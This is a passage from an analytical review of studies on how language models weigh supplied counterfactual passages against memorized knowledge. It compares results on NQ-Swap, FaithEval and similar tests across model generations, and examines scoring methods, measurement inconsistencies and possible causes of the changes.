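Whether one model appears to improve on another can depend on the measure. FiD had a lower memorization ratio than GPT-3, but GPT-3 gave the passage's answer 21 points more often.

If a study publishes only the share of passage answers, *p<sub>s</sub>*, the ratio can be anywhere from zero, if all the remaining answers match neither source, to 1 − *p<sub>s</sub>*, if they all come from memory. T5's 47% would allow any ratio up to 53%. If a study publishes only the retention rate, the ratio can be anywhere from that rate to 100%, so Pythia's ratio of 62% could not be calculated from its 43% retention rate alone.

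Jeripity Venkata cites a 49-point gap between two studies to show the effect of coherent writing, but the gap compares opposite measures. The 47% misattributed to the 2021 study is meant as the share of cases in which models ignored the passage, while the later study's 96% is the share in which they followed it. Models that follow a passage 96% of the time can ignore it at most 4% of the time, so comparing the rates at which models ignored the passage would give a gap of at least 43 points. Even the corrected gap couldn't show the effect of coherent writing, because the two studies also used different models and questions.

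### The same test on successive models

In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same swapped passages and prompt, which included two worked examples and an instruction to use only the supplied references. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the answer in passages for PopQA and TriviaQA questions. The table shows how often ordinary decoding produced exactly the passage's answer.

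| Model | NQ-Swap | PopQA, rewritten | TriviaQA, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 66.8% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 68.4% | 64.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.2% | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.4% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

From Llama 2 (2023) to Qwen3 (2025), the exact-match score rose by about 9 points on NQ-Swap and by 17 to 18 points on the other two sets. This is the clearest sign that newer models of similar size follow altered passages more often. But the table mixes chat and base models, and exact match also favors short, tidy answers. The NQ-Swap scores are consistent with a memorization ratio of up to 33% for Llama 2 and up to 25% for Qwen3, so they don't prove that Qwen3 relies less on memory than Llama 2.

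The published scores also imply that some part of the test or the scoring must have differed from what Yu, Xing and colleagues describe. They say every NQ-Swap item appeared once with the passage and once without, so overall exact match should be at least half the score with the passage. For Llama 2 that minimum is 33.4%, but they report 32.1%, and the other three models also fall below their minimums.

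The scoring method alone can change results more than several years of model progress. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* reports 88% for Qwen3 8B on other NQ-Swap items, scored by comparing the likelihoods of two answers. That is 13 points above the same model's exact-match score here, while the gain from Llama 2 to Qwen3 was 9 points.

In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used fixed prompts to test six models: four sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B v0.3. They scored answers by word overlap with the expected answer, which gives partial credit. The average score was 76.0 on original Natural Questions passages and 56.9 on swapped passages for the same questions. Telling the models to use only the passage, even if it contradicted what they knew, raised the swapped score to 60.3 and left the original score unchanged. The gain is small compared with the effects of rewording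 in other studies, perhaps because the standard prompt already told the models to use the passage.

Results on FaithEval differ. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists the original scores on FaithEval's counterfactual task for models up to 2024. The score is the share of questions on which a model chose the passage's false answer, which FaithEval counts as correct.

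| Family | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57.1% (GPT-3.5 Turbo), 41.2% (GPT-4 Turbo), 47.5% (GPT-4o), 50.9% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Llama | 66.5% (3, 8B), 68.5% (3.1, 8B), 55.2% (3.1, 70B) |
| Phi | 75.7% (3 mini), 66.8% (3.5 mini), 60.8% (3 medium) |
| Mistral | 73.8% (7B v0.3), 58.3% (Nemo) |
| Gemma 2 | 55.7% (9B), 55.7% (27B) |
| Command | 69.3% (R), 73.6% (R+) |
| Anthropic | 73.9% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

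With about 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly three points. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16 points below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the larger Llama, Phi and Mistral models scored 13 to 16 points below the smaller ones. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* suggests that larger models rely more on their memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ don't fit that explanation, and the two Gemma models had the same score. There was no clear difference between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the newer Phi mini scored 9 points below the older one.

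FaithEval's results may differ from NQ-Swap's partly because of the passages. A FaithEval passage may state that wood is magnetic, which a model can reject from general knowledge of physics. Swapped names are often harder to judge that way. *HalluLens* adds that developers now prioritize factual accuracy, which discourages models from accepting such claims.

A recent model can still lose a lot of accuracy when the supplied data contradict known facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in database tables and asked the same questions of both versions. On questions that combine several rows or periods, GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy fell from 77.03% to 58.11%. Those percentages match 57 and 43 correct answers out of 74, which would give each a margin of error of about 10 points. Many explanations for changed answers cited real-world facts instead of the table, which supports memory as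 a cause.

When researchers filter a dataset separately for each model, the models may be tested on different items. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* examined Natural Questions swaps and found faulty ones, in which the original answer remained somewhere in the passage. These made up 37% of the items used with a Llama model and 57% of those used with a Gemma model. The Llama model scored 85% on clean items and 61% on faulty ones, so with no change in its behavior it would score 76% on the items selected for it and 71% on those selected for Gemma.

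Commercial models can also become unavailable before anyone repeats a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unavailable when Lai and Huang ran their questions about older events, so their results for it cover only newer events. They recommend keeping the passages, prompts, model versions, answers and grades so that later researchers can repeat the comparison.

### Possible causes of change

Direct evidence supports fine-tuning on the test questions as a cause of high memorized-answer rates. The same T5 reader had a far higher ratio on its training questions than on new ones with unfamiliar answers, though it probably also knew fewer of the new answers. The high rates of 2021 therefore come from an unusual situation, and a later model that never trained on the test questions can score lower without being better at using the passage.

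Greater knowledge has the opposite effect, because a model can keep only answers it has learned. On Lai and Huang's older events, GPT-5.1 knew 78% of the answers and DeepSeek V3 knew 41%. With the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers and DeepSeek adopted 79.9%. If GPT-5.1 had known only 41% of the answers, but had adopted false ones at the same rates for known and unknown items, its overall rate would have been about 59%. If DeepSeek had known 78%, its overall rate would have been about 69%. By this estimate, knowledge explains roughly 10 to 16 of the 37 percentage points between them, and the rest reflects how they treated the passage. The estimate is rough because the items that only GPT-5.1 knew are probably harder.

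In direct comparisons, instruction tuning changed the use of memory by large amounts, but not in a consistent direction. In *Memory vs. Context*, it raised the use of memory for capitals by 41.4 points in the Ministral-3 family, while Qwen3's post-training lowered it by 10.0. For official languages, the use of memory rose by 10.0 points in Ministral-3 and fell by 31.8 in Qwen3. An earlier paper, *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), ran NQ-Swap and 14 other tasks on 20 open models with the same software. Five of seven fine-tuned models had a higher combined faithfulness score than their base versions, by up to 5.3 points. But that score is weak evidence about swapped passages because it also covers tasks such as summarization, which accounted for much of the gain in Mistral's Instruct model.

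The evidence on reasoning training is more limited. Ministral-3's Reasoning versions gave the remembered answer 26 percentage points less often than its Instruct versions, averaged over six kinds of fact, although the ten-token limit left them no room to reason. In Lai and Huang's test, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 mini knew similar shares of the older answers, 62% and 60%. On items they knew, o4-mini adopted far fewer false answers than GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt told them to give the answer they believed, but nearly as many when the prompt favoured the passage. Reasoning may have helped o4-mini follow whichever instruction the prompt gave, but the two models also differ in other ways.

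*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) is a closer match because it includes the same models with thinking on and off. When told to use only the document, its eight models followed it in 95.0% to 99.0% of cases and never kept their own answers. These rates are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference between the two modes. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) applies a similar before-and-after design to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. It measures accuracy on a document separately from how the model responds when the key evidence changes, which helps distinguish better answers from closer reading.

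More persuasive passages can lower the memorized-answer rate without any change in the model. In *Memory vs. Context*, coherent paragraphs lowered it for all 31 models. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Qwen3 8B preferred the passage's answer on 98% of items with the generated passages from Xie and colleagues. That was ten percentage points more than on NQ-Swap, though the questions also differed. A move from swapped to generated passages between 2021 and 2024 could therefore look like improvement in the models.

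Exposure to the public datasets is the least tested explanation. Ju and colleagues, for example, publish each question with both versions of the passage and both answers, and offer the set for training as well as evaluation. A model trained on such data might memorize particular substitutes or learn more generally to follow altered passages. The general effect can carry over to other datasets, since the 2021 remedy of training on Natural Questions swaps also lowered the ratio on NewsQA. Exposure could therefore have affected newer models, but this result isn't evidence that their developers used these datasets.

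One way to check for leaked answers would be to ask the questions without a passage. A model that named Mary Quant as the guardian of heaven's gates would almost certainly have seen the altered item. Another would be to rerun the substitution program with new names and compare the scores, though this would not detect a general habit learned from altered items. Questions about events after a model's training avoid leaked answers, but they also remove most of the conflict, as Lai and Huang's newer events did.
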